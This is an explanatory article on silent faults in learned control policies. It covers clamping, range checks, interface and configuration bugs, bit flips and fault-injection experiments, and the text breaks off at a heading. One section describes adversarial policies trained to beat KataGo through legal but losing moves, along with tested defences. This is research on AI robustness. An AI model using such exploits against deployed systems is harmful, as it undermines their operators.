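# Undetected wrong outputs from learned control policies, and what action clamping and sanity checks do about them

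## What is a learned control policy, and when is its output wrong?

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into commands and is trained rather than written as rules by an engineer. Its commands may go to a robot's motors, a trading account, a treatment plan or a game. Some wrong outputs stop the program or print a warning. Others are the wrong command even though they have the right type, the right size and a plausible value. A fault that makes a value wrong without raising an error or warning is called a *silent fault*.

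### The control loop

A walking robot might have a waist joint whose motor leans the trunk sideways. Fifty times a second, the robot's computer collects an *observation*, a list of numbers such as joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the body. The policy maps that list to an *action*, which for this joint is a single number between -1 and 1. Zero commands an upright posture, a positive number a lean to the right, and a negative number a lean to the left. The trunk moves, the sensor readings change slightly, and the loop repeats. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder to change a light bulb. It uses the same rate and range, which are ordinary, for all 53 of the robot's joints.

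An observation usually leaves something out. For example, no sensor on that robot can tell whether the socket is holding the bulb or the bulb is only resting in the same position, so Bushuyeu and colleagues leave this information out of the policy's standard observation, even though the simulator has it.

In reinforcement learning, each step also yields a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, such as a little for height gained on the ladder and a large deduction for a fall. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to a success, a failure or a time limit. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the formula

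G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a second later than another (50 steps, for the waist joint) counts for about 60% as much. A *critic* is a second learned function, which estimates the return to expect from a state or from an action in that state.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The policy acts with some randomness, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better returns become more likely. Nobody supplies the correct action, which Bista treats as the main difference from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its answer. Imitation learning does supply actions, but only for the situations that the demonstrators met. People demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training fits the network to what they did. *Deployment-Time Reliability of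 Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) credits large-scale imitation with the most compelling results in robot manipulation to date, but reports that the best such policies remain sensitive to lighting, object positions and the wording of instructions.

### From the network's output to the motor

The *raw action* is the number the network outputs. It passes through several pieces of software before reaching the motor, and the *applied action* is what the machine receives after all corrections. Suppose the raw action for the waist joint is 1.4.

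Rescaling converts the action into physical units. Bushuyeu and colleagues add 0.5 radians times the action to the standing angle, so an action of 1.4 commands a lean of 0.7 radians, or 40 degrees. The scale and the starting point are settings in a file, and changing either one changes the meaning of every command. These settings also differ from robot to robot, so the same action produces different movements. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds the scaled action to fixed nominal joint angles, while *HumanoidNDM* (2026) adds it to a reference angle that moves along with a recorded motion. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the action for the rear wheel sets a speed, because a wheel's position has no bound.

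The *clamp* then replaces any number outside fixed limits with the nearest limit. With actions limited to the range from -1 to 1, the target can lie at most 0.5 radians from standing, so 0.7 becomes 0.5. (Many programs clamp before rescaling, which gives the same result if the limits are in matching units.) Clamping is common early in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the advice page of the Stable-Baselines3 software library, most algorithms draw continuous actions from a bell curve that starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 32% of draws from such a curve fall outside the range from -1 to 1.

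A *safety filter* uses the state of the system as well as the action, and replaces actions that fail its safety conditions. If the robot's arm would strike its thigh at any lean beyond 0.35 radians, the filter lowers the target from 0.5 to 0.35. In the policy's units, that is an applied action of 0.7, half the raw action of 1.4. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put such a filter between trained policies and the motors of two real robots, an arm and a humanoid. At every control step, their program computes a motion that stays close to the policy's command and respects limits on joint angle, speed, torque and collision. Each change that a clamp or safety filter makes to the raw action is an *intervention*, so the example above includes two, one by the clamp and one by the filter.

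The motor driver converts the target angle into torque, usually by this rule:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

*STRIDE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, sets the gains Kp and Kd to 60 and 3. If the trunk is at rest at a lean of 0.2 radians, a target of 0.35 then produces 60 × 0.15 = 9 newton-metres. The driver also clamps the torque at the motor's limit. The driver runs faster than the policy, updating the torque four times per action in the light-bulb benchmark. The bicycle robot's driver runs at 200 updates a second in simulation and 8,000 on the hardware. Muraccioli and colleagues conclude that the effective output of such a policy is the torque, not the joint angle, because the policy learned with the driver in the loop. Different gains would change the torque each action produces, and a log of the actions alone would not show the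 change.

Bista advises engineers to log both the raw action, as "proposed", and the applied action, as "executed". Someone who sees only the applied 0.7 cannot tell that the network's output was twice as large.

### Well formed, within limits, right for the situation

An action is well formed if it has the right type and shape. It is within limits if every number in it lies in the permitted range. An action can meet both conditions and still be wrong for the situation.

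*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used interface between simulators and training programs, in which every simulated environment declares an "action space" that defines the valid actions. *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, a blog post on training robots in simulation, gives the action space of a four-legged robot with 12 joints as `Box(-100.0, 100.0, (12,), float32)`. This line specifies the type, shape and limits of an action: twelve 32-bit numbers between -100 and 100. At the robot's scale of 0.25, those limits allow a joint to turn 1,432 degrees in either direction, nearly four full turns, so an action can be well within them and still be absurd. Stable-Baselines3 recommends normalised actions partly because forgetting to normalise them can harm learning and is difficult to debug.

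A range test is a simple *sanity check*, a test of whether a value is plausible, which reports a failure and need not change the value. Tighter limits make it stronger, but a wrong command can still fall within them. For example, the waist joint's limits are -1 and 1, so 0.3 and -0.3 both pass. Each is a single 32-bit number, equally far from the nearest limit. From an upright posture, 0.3 sets a target 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) to the right and starts with 9 newton-metres of torque, and -0.3 does the same to the left. If the robot is holding a heavy bag in its left hand, it must lean right to keep its weight over its feet, so 0.3 is a good command and -0.3 pulls the robot over.

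The number -0.3 is not suspicious in itself, because it would be the correct command if the bag were in the right hand. *STRIDE* uses this left-right symmetry in training. With a probability of one half, the program replaces each piece of stored experience with an equally valid mirror image, which swaps the legs and flips the sign of every sideways observation and action.

A check on the action alone therefore cannot determine whether a command is correct. The command -0.3 is correct when the bag is in the right hand and wrong when it is in the left, so a check that always treats -0.3 the same way will either block a correct command or pass a wrong one. The check also requires the observation and a way to work out from it what the robot should do, which is the problem the policy was trained to solve.

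### The missing answer key

In software testing, a test oracle is the source of expected answers. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from the Test* that policies trained by reinforcement learning generally lack one, because the best possible solution in the complex environments where people use them is either unknown or too hard to compute. Small, fully known models are an exception, but they don't cover cases like a walking robot with a bag in its hand. For these small models, a model checker, which is a program that calculates exact results from the model, can rank the available actions in each state. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses such rankings to grade a language model's statements about a policy.

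Testers mostly get around the problem by judging whole episodes. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the oracle takes a complete trajectory and returns pass or fail. A method from He and colleagues trains a challenger policy on the records of the policy under test, starts both from the same position, and reports a problem wherever the challenger earns the higher return. It found an average of 2,518 problems per environment across five simulated environments. Any difference in return counted, so the figure includes trivial shortfalls as well as serious ones. *Gimitest* (2026) compares starting angles in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. If a policy succeeds from one angle but fails from an easier one, it has a bug, whatever the ideal action may be. The search found more than 100 such bugs. These methods are useful, but a ten-second episode at 50 commands a second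 contains 500 actions, and a failing result doesn't identify which one was wrong.

An answer key for single actions would also need some tolerance. A command of 0.28 or 0.33 is probably about as good as 0.3. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts an action a as acceptable in state s if

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) < δ

Here Q is the expected return after an action, a* is the best action, and δ is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. With a small δ, only the best actions pass, while a large δ rules out only actions that greatly reduce the return. Applying the rule requires accurate values of Q, which the study obtained by first learning an optimal policy for the target task. Acceptable actions can also be far apart. A robot arm may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two commands would make it hit the obstacle. A sudden jump from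 one action to another may therefore be an error or a switch between two workable plans. Agia notes that the actions of policies trained on varied demonstrations can differ greatly from one step to the next, which makes failures harder to detect.

The effect of a wrong output also depends on the commands that follow it. A torque of 9 newton-metres in the wrong direction, acting for 20 milliseconds on a trunk with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², turns it by about a tenth of a degree. The next command can correct this, but twenty-five such commands in a row carry the trunk to the wrong side. Many failures develop this way. Agia describes them as the product of several prediction errors linked over time, which tests of one input and output at a time do not fully capture.

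Whether an action was a mistake can even depend on the actions that follow it. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained 50 policies to trade in a simulated market with noisy signals, and looked for moments when a policy held its position although a near-optimal reference solution recommended a trade. Compared with this reference, which had more information than the policies, 49 of the 50 missed a substantial share of the available gains. When the comparison was restricted to what each policy could observe at that moment, the number fell to 38. The researchers then tested what would happen if one of these policies made the recommended trade once and then returned to its usual behavior. Weighted by the size of the missed advantage, 99.3% of these trades turned out worse than doing nothing. But a rule built from the same recommendations earned more than the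 original policy in all 50 cases when it chose the action at every step.

Both results are correct because they answer different questions. Whether a single action was wrong depends on what information the policy had and on which policy acts next. In a simulated market with known equations, one can fix both and calculate whether the action was wrong. This is usually impossible with a physical robot, so in practice "wrong" tends to mean that the episode went badly or that the command looks clearly bad to someone who knows the task.

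### Software faults and bad decisions

Two different problems can cause the waist motor to receive a command of -0.3 when 0.3 was needed. The policy may have received an accurate observation and produced -0.3, perhaps because its training never included a heavy bag. In that case, the policy worked as trained, but the decision was bad. Alternatively, the policy would have produced the right command, but the software around it flipped a sign or delivered the observation from the previous step.

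Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, study faults in the surrounding software, where the program that runs the environment exchanges data with the program that trains the policy. They define a fault as a case where the environment receives a different action from the one the trainer sent, or the trainer receives a different observation or reward from the one the environment reported. They point out that a range check would pass a value that is out of date or rounded.

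Under this definition, software faults of that kind can be checked against a known correct value, because the number received should equal the number sent. Comparing records of the two is enough to detect the fault. A bad decision has no such correct value, so if the policy itself chose -0.3, the records match and comparing them reveals no error. The remedies also differ, since a flipped sign needs a corrected line of code, whereas a bad decision may call for more training, other data or a different reward.

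Some failures can be classed either as policy errors or as faults in the surrounding system. Muraccioli and colleagues took a trained policy for a robot arm and, without changing the policy, replaced the initial posture used in training with the manufacturer's default. The arm ran past a joint limit, and the hardware shut itself down. An engineer could fairly call this a configuration error or a policy failure outside the training conditions. A software fault during training is also hard to classify, because it can alter what the network learns. Even if the software later works correctly, the policy will still make the decisions it learned from the faulty data.

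## How can an output pass type, shape and range checks and still be wrong?

A type check confirms that a value is of the declared kind, such as a 32-bit number, and a shape check confirms that a list has the declared length. A range check compares each number with fixed limits. A not-a-number check looks for NaN, the value that computer arithmetic produces for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. All four test the form of an output, so they miss any fault that replaces one well-formed number with another. Such faults can start in the software that passes numbers between programs, in the settings that give the numbers a physical meaning, in the hardware that stores them, or in the policy itself.

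### Values that arrive late, in the wrong place or with the wrong sign

A policy often runs in a different program from the simulator or robot it controls, and sometimes on a different machine. An interface carries observations to the policy and actions back. If the interface repeats the previous observation, the policy for the waist joint works from readings that are 20 milliseconds old. If the trunk is swinging at 2 radians per second, the angle the policy receives is off by 0.04 radians, a little over 2 degrees. That angle was correct one step earlier, so no range limit could exclude it.

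Training software usually runs many copies of a simulated robot side by side, and an indexing mistake can give one robot its neighbour's observation, in which every number is a real reading. Rounding can also cause harmful errors, mainly in large numbers. In a 16-bit format, 0.3 becomes 0.30005, which makes no practical difference to a motor. But between 1,024 and 2,048 the format can store only whole numbers, so a vehicle's position of 1,500.4 metres becomes 1,500.

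Gou and Lu list nine silent faults found in practice, most of them in public training libraries. In version 1.22 of PettingZoo, a library for environments with several agents, some continuous actions became integers before reaching the environment. Python converts them by dropping everything after the decimal point, so 0.3 and -0.9 on the waist joint would both become 0. The robot would stand upright whatever the policy commanded, and a range check would pass because 0 is in the middle of the permitted range. A strict type check right after the conversion would catch the integer, but a check before the conversion, or after the program had turned 0 back into 0.0, would not.

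Other bugs on the list altered the data a policy learns from. The RLlib library gave a reward of 0 to any agent that had no last observation, regardless of what the environment had awarded. Tianshou, another library, dropped the rewards that a player earned while its opponent was moving. SuperSuit overwrote the last observation of an episode with information from the reset that followed. In a combat game with many units, one program padded the records of dead units with filler steps, and the training algorithm learned from the filler as if it were real.

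The logs can be wrong too. Gou and Lu wrote an environment that pays rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five steps, so every episode has a return of 15. In one mode, Gymnasium 1.3 logged a return of 15 for the first episode in each environment, but left out the first reward in every later episode and logged a return of 14 and a length of four steps. Version 1.4 fixed the fault.

Gou and Lu discovered several of the nine themselves, none through an error message. Structural mistakes were much easier to find. When Gou and Lu sent rows in the wrong order or left out a reward, their interface rejected the message and raised an error within ten seconds.

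A reversed sign, as in the waist example, passes every check on a normalised action. After rescaling to radians, the fault is easier to catch on a joint that bends only one way. If a knee moves between 0 and 2.4 radians, a command of 1.2 with its sign reversed becomes -1.2, which is outside the limits. The waist leans equally far in both directions, so its reversed commands still pass.

The order of a list is another convention that can't be determined from the numbers alone. A humanoid with 29 joints takes 29 numbers, and a list that wrongly puts the right leg before the left has the same length and similar values to the correct one. Software packages use different orders. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, a guide to moving policies from one of the company's simulators to another, covers differences in both joint order and quaternion order.

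A quaternion describes an orientation by four numbers, w, x, y and z, whose squares add up to 1. Some programs write w first and others write it last. An upright robot has w = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a program that puts w first writes (1, 0, 0, 0). A program that puts w last reads the same list as x = 1, a half-turn about the x axis, so the upright robot appears upside down. The squares still add up to 1, so the list passes even a quaternion check on that sum.

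Both orders can occur within one project. NVlabs' *Coordinate Frame and Rotation Conventions* documents a codebase in which w comes first everywhere except in calls to SciPy, a scientific library that puts it last. The order can also change between versions of the same software. Isaac Lab, a package for training robots in simulation, changed its default from w first to w last in its 3.0 beta release.

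Quaternions are also ambiguous in sign, since reversing the signs of all four components leaves the orientation unchanged. A network trained on only one version may respond badly to the other. *RDGen* (Zhu, Zou et al., 2026) avoids the problem by giving its policy both versions at every step.

*vla-eval* (2026) measured how much a related mismatch can lower the success rate of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Its software converted each quaternion into an axis and an angle. A turn of 200 degrees about an upward axis is the same as a turn of 160 degrees about a downward one, but the first is written as (0, 0, 3.49) and the second as (0, 0, -2.79). One model's own code used the first form, and the evaluation software initially used the second. The model's success rate fell from 97% to 83% on one set of simulated tasks and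 from 95% to 56% on another. For a different model, taking the robot's state from the wrong source cut success from 97.8% to 42%.

The researchers knew something was wrong because they had reference scores to compare with. Without them, a policy that succeeds 83% of the time just looks slightly weaker. They found each cause only by comparing intermediate values with those of a reference implementation.

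### Correct actions with the wrong settings

Rescaling can also go wrong. Suppose a policy learned to control an arm whose elbow moves between 0 and 2 radians, with this conversion:

target = lowest angle + (action + 1)/2 × (highest angle − lowest angle)

An action of 0.2 then gives a target of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 radians. If someone loads the settings of another robot, whose elbow moves between -1 and 1.5 radians, the same action gives -1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.5 radians. Both targets are within the limits of both robots, but with a forearm 30 centimetres long, the hand ends up 21 centimetres from where it should be.

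A range check on the raw action can't detect this fault, because the raw action is still 0.2. Checking the target against the real elbow's limits catches actions below -0.2, because they produce negative angles. Actions in the remaining 60% of the range produce targets that pass the check but are wrong by 0.5 to 0.8 radians.

Vision-language-action models depend heavily on such settings. Several well-known ones, including OpenVLA, scale their actions using percentiles calculated from the training data. Citing earlier work, *FAN* (2026) notes that changing the scaling data can change what the robot does even when the network's weights stay the same. Comparing the weights alone would therefore not reveal the change.

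Settings also determine whether an action is an absolute position for the hand or a displacement from its current position. Models differ in which they output, but both are lists of seven numbers, and *vla-eval* describes them as indistinguishable from the data alone. If the software treats an absolute position of 0.4 metres as a displacement, it moves the target another 0.4 metres at every step. In the study's test, this confusion reduced the success rate to 0%.

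The speed a command produces also depends on the control rate. A displacement of 5 millimetres per step means 25 centimetres a second at 50 steps a second, and 50 centimetres a second at 100. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) list mismatched control rates among the small software differences that can make a policy behave unexpectedly on a real robot, along with filters and safety checks missing from the simulation. They add that motor manufacturers often build filters and rate limits into firmware that engineers cannot inspect, so even an accurate log of commands may not show what the motor received.

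### A dancing humanoid with corrupted settings

In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) describes how wrong settings made a real robot fall. The robot, a 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid weighing about 35 kilograms, had to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance that Shehata copied from a video of a professional dancer. Shehata trained the policy in simulation, where the first version completed 98% of its ten-second practice episodes. Shehata then exported the policy to a file for the robot's computer.

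The file contained the network and eleven entries of settings, including the default posture, the length of the dance, and the stiffness and damping of each joint (the gains Kp and Kd in the motor rule). The robot's software reads them from the file because its walking controller and the dance policy use the same motors with very different gains. For example, the stiffest leg joint has a gain of 300 for walking and about 99 for dancing. The software rewrites the gains each time it switches between the two.

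Some exported files made the robot tremble, veer and fall, although the policy had performed very well in simulation. The files loaded normally and contained the correct network, and no error message appeared. Each time Shehata exported the policy again, the robot was unstable in a different way.

The cause was the random variation used in training. To prepare the policy for a robot that differs from the simulated one, the simulation varied joint stiffness by up to 20% either way and shifted the default joint angles by up to 0.02 radians. The export program read its settings from this running simulation, and under certain conditions it wrote values altered by the random variation to the file. This would also explain why each export produced a different kind of instability.

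A gain of 99 that has changed by 20% is still a positive, finite and plausible number. The policy's actions may also have been fine. With a gain of 48 instead of 60 on the waist motor, the same action in the earlier example would produce 7.2 newton-metres of torque instead of 9.

Shehata does not publish the corrupted values or the exact conditions that produced them, so the failure is not fully explained. A policy trained with gains varying by 20% ought to tolerate that much variation. The corrupted values may have been off by more than 20%, or the real robot may have had less margin for error than the simulated one.

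Shehata changed the export program to prevent the fault and wrote a test that detects a corrupted file from its contents alone. A repair tool restores the correct settings within seconds, without retraining. Another test catches a second silent failure, in which files have no settings at all. For the third to eleventh versions of the policy, Shehata used only validated or repaired files and reports stable deployments. Under the last two versions, the robot danced for 9.7 minutes without a safety rope. Each version had fewer than ten graded trials, all on one type of robot, so the case is evidence that this fault can happen but little evidence of how common it is. Any project that randomises a simulation and exports settings from it could have the same problem.

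### A suspected scaling error in ROBOGATE

In *ROBOGATE*, a company's study of robot testing, Kim (2026) ran seven vision-language-action models through 68 simulated industrial tasks. One of the models, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 of the tasks. Kim suggests the likely cause was a mismatch of action scale that made the arm overshoot, but reports no test of this explanation.

The suspicion is reasonable because the software multiplied position commands by 20 millimetres and rotation commands by 0.05 radians, and Kim reports no separate factors for individual models. If a model had been trained with an output of 1 meaning 5 millimetres, the arm would move four times as far as it should, and every command could still be within limits.

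All seven models failed all 68 tasks, including one that had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in another simulator. Kim attributes this gap to differences in graphics, physics and scenery, and rules out a fault in the test software because a scripted controller completed every task. The controller's success proves that the tasks were possible, but it is weaker evidence that the action scaling was correct, unless the controller's commands went through the same conversion. *vla-eval* reports that a model from the same family scored 0% in a simulator, then 59.7% after a software patch. Rerunning SmolVLA with several scale factors would be a simple test of Kim's explanation.

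### Bit flips that leave a plausible number

Hardware can also change a number after the software has computed it correctly. Radiation or a failing component sometimes flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its approximate size, and 23 for its digits. The effect of each of the 32 possible flips on a single command is easy to calculate.

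If the waist command is 0.3, two of the 32 possible single-bit flips take it out of range, to 1.2 and to about 10³⁸. The other 30 leave it between -1 and 1. Flipping the sign bit gives -0.3, the command that pulls the robot over when it is carrying the bag in its left hand. Flips in the exponent can give 0.15, 0.019 or one of four values so close to zero that the robot would stand upright. Flips in the 23 fraction bits do less harm. They leave the command between 0.27 and 0.43, and 16 of them change it by less than 0.001.

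A not-a-number (NaN) check catches none of these bit flips. NaN requires all eight exponent bits to be 1, and no single flip can produce that pattern in a number between -1 and 1. A range check catches only the two flips that move the value outside that interval.

A bit flip in a stored network weight lasts longer than one in an action. It remains until the program reloads the weights file, and until then it can affect the response to every observation. The result may look like a slightly different policy to someone watching the robot. Error-correcting memory repairs single-bit flips in stored data, but it does not protect a calculation in progress.

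### Bad decisions by an intact policy

Even when the software, settings and hardware all work correctly, a policy may output the wrong action in a situation unlike those in its training. Shehata's dancing robot, for example, reliably fell on a foam mat, even with policies that completed the dance on a hard floor. One early version got through the dance on foam, but only with a person steadying the robot. The simulated ground in training varied in friction and bounce but was always rigid.

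An observation can also be slightly wrong in a way that training did not include. The robot estimates its position from its own movements, and the estimate drifts. The random noise added in training averaged out to zero, so the policy learned to rely on the estimate. On the real robot, the policy followed the drifting estimate and moved the robot sideways. A range check would accept an estimate that is wrong by 15 centimetres, because the position is still plausible.

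For the third version, Shehata added a constant position error of up to 15 centimetres to each training episode. That version danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope, longer than any earlier version. Shehata then turned the added error off to export a policy and did not turn it back on, so the next eight versions trained without it. In recordings of a 9.7-minute performance, the robot finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. Shehata thinks drift in the position estimate probably contributed, but has not yet tested whether restoring the added error would help.

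### Legal but losing moves in Go

In a game, an opponent can search for situations that a policy misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go at the time. KataGo's network includes both a policy, which proposes moves, and a critic, which estimates the chance of winning. The program examines possible continuations before it chooses a move, and the number of positions it examines, called visits, determines much of its strength. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

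Wang and colleagues trained adversary networks to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversaries could only place stones or pass. The best one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by leading it into positions where KataGo made terrible moves.

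KataGo's losing moves were all legal. A player in Go either chooses one of at most 361 points or passes, so a program that checked only for legality would have approved every move KataGo made in the games it lost.

An earlier adversary had induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 games in a test. The rule worked because the mistake was always a pass. The stronger adversary instead got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. The mistakes that allowed this were ordinary moves, so there was no one type of move to forbid.

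An alarm based on KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning would usually have sounded too late. For most of a typical lost game, that estimate was above 99%. It then collapsed, often just one move before the opponent captured the ring. In some games it swung widely before settling on a loss. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the estimate could stay high for many moves after the position was beyond saving.

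More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's method from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of training games from positions with vulnerable rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but retrained adversaries succeeded. One of these won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the project's own summary. After the developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, another adversary beat the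 May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

Another defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended network, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence offered some protection. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original network's design. The new program lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary adapted to it.

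Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack is fairly easy, but that new variants still succeed. Human players can learn to protect a ring after a short explanation, but KataGo still evaluated new kinds of ring incorrectly after training on many examples.

These positions are rare in normal play. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. Most robots do not face an opponent that searches for their mistakes, so the win rates do not predict how often a robot will fail. They do show that a policy with excellent average performance can still make severe errors that its own critic does not detect. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with weaker policies in simulated robotics, where an opponent could often win by causing only small changes in the other robot's actions.

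### Which faults the four checks detect

The table assumes checks on one value at a time, with no record of earlier steps and no second copy for comparison.

| Fault | Type | Shape | Range | Not-a-number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old observation or action delivered again | No | No | No | No |
| Observation from another copy of the robot | No | No | No | No |
| Number rounded to 16 bits | Only while it is still in the 16-bit format | No | Rarely | No |
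| Continuous action converted to an integer | Only straight after the conversion | No | No | No |
| Reversed sign | No | No | Only if the limits are not symmetrical | No |
| Joints in the wrong order | No | No | Only if the joints have different limits | No |
| Quaternion in the wrong order or with opposite signs | No | No | No | No |
| Absolute position treated as a displacement | No | No | Only if the limits on displacement are tight | No |
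| Another robot's scaling | No | No | Only if the converted command leaves the real robot's limits | No |
| Corrupted motor gains | No | No | Only if the gains have tight limits of their own | No |
| One flipped bit in a command of 0.3 | No | No | 2 of the 32 possible flips | No |
| Bad decision on an unfamiliar surface | No | No | Only if the command is also extreme | No |
| Legal but losing move in Go | No | No | No | No |

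## Does the learning curve or a test score show the fault?

A learning curve plots the logged return against training time. Gou and Lu inserted faults on purpose and found that a rising curve is weak evidence that the software around the policy works. People tend to trust a rising curve because a policy trained on wrong data ought to learn badly. Gou and Lu had relied on the same reasoning when they built PlugRL, which lets a training program exchange observations, actions and rewards with simulators on other machines. They had taken the fact that policies still learned as evidence that the exchange was correct.

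### Inserting faults on purpose

The experiment used four simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), hopping on one leg (Hopper) and pushing an object to a goal with a seven-joint arm (Pusher). The training program was the Stable-Baselines3 version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Gou and Lu wrote 21 faults for the boundary between simulator and trainer, plus two that apply only to Hopper. Most replaced an observation, action or reward with zeros, the previous step's value or the value from a neighbouring copy of the simulator, or rounded it to 16 bits. Others clamped actions to half their range, falsely reported the end of an episode, or skipped a step and made up its result. Two further faults changed only the trainer's log, by leaving out each episode's first reward or recording the episode as one step too short.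 The set covers every kind of boundary fault on Gou and Lu's list of bugs found in practice, and adds others, such as skipped steps.

Separate runs tested each fault with a single value changed in the whole run, with 1% of the values changed, and with every value changed. On Pendulum, runs also tested 0.1% and 10%. Each combination ran with three seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines everything in training that depends on chance, such as the network's initial weights. This made 900 faulty runs, not counting the log faults.

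Five checks then judged the runs:

- The gain threshold takes the mean logged return at the end of training, subtracts the mean at the start, and raises an alarm if the difference is below a bar fixed in advance. On Pendulum the bar was 500.
- The seed-spread check compares the final return with those of ten fault-free runs that differ only in their seeds. It raises an alarm if the return is more than three standard deviations from their mean.
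- Byte identity compares the final network weights with those of a fault-free run with the same seed. On one machine, training through PlugRL is deterministic, so two correct runs end with weights that match to the last bit.
- The episode record is a list of episodes, with their lengths and returns, kept beside the simulator and compared with the trainer's log.
- The step ledger consists of two records of every step. One, at the simulator, holds what it received and returned, and the other, at the trainer, holds what it sent and received. A program compares them step by step.

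The gain threshold and the seed-spread check use only the learning curve. They formalise what an engineer does by looking at the plot.

### What the curves and test scores showed

When the fault changed 10% of the values or fewer, the gain threshold detected at most 10% of the runs on each task, and the seed-spread check detected at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the gain threshold detected only 33% to 48% of the runs, depending on the task.

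The table gives some of the results on Pendulum when the fault affected every value. Each number is how many of the three runs the check detected.

| Fault | Gain threshold | Seed spread | Byte identity | Episode record | Step ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation rounded to 16 bits | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Observation one step old | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Action one step old | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
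| Action clamped to half its range | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Action from a neighbouring copy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward one step old | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward always zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First reward of each episode missing from the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The gain threshold mostly detected faults that made learning impossible or emptied the log. A policy that received every observation one step late still improved enough to pass the threshold with all three seeds.

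A separate test of the finished policies revealed little more. Gou and Lu ran 1,060 of them for 50 episodes each on a fresh, fault-free simulator, with the randomness in their actions turned off. Of the 900 training runs with a fault at the boundary, 728 had passed both curve checks. Of those, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. The other five were all on Pendulum, each with a different combination of fault and dose. The faults may have damaged these policies, but with only 13 fault-free runs for comparison, some of the low scores could also be due to unlucky seeds.

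### A perfect score from a policy that learned nothing

Rewards in Pendulum and Pusher are penalties, so the best possible return is 0. If a fault turns every reward into 0, the logged score is perfect in every episode, even though training has no reward signal to use. In the clean test, policies trained this way scored between -1,196 and -1,639 on Pendulum and between -99 and -129 on Pusher.

Both curve checks detected this fault on Pendulum. A flat line at 0 has a gain of 0, far below 500, and a final return of 0 is too high to be consistent with the other seeds. But a test that only required a high enough final return would have passed all of these runs, and they would have ranked first in a table of final scores.

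Clamping actions to half their range had a milder effect. The pendulum's motor normally accepts torques from -2 to 2, which is too little to lift the rod directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. This takes longer when torques are limited to between -1 and 1. The return still rose by more than 500 with every seed, so the gain threshold detected nothing. The seed-spread check detected all three runs when the clamp affected every action, one of three when it affected 1% of actions, and none when it affected a single action.

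An engineer who had trained ten healthy policies would therefore have noticed the permanent clamp, but an engineer with only this run's learning curve would have seen normal progress. The trainer's records would not have helped, because they contain the torques the policy requested, before clamping. The fault was also not visible in the episode record, because the rewards the trainer logged were the ones the simulator gave.

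### Why training hides faults

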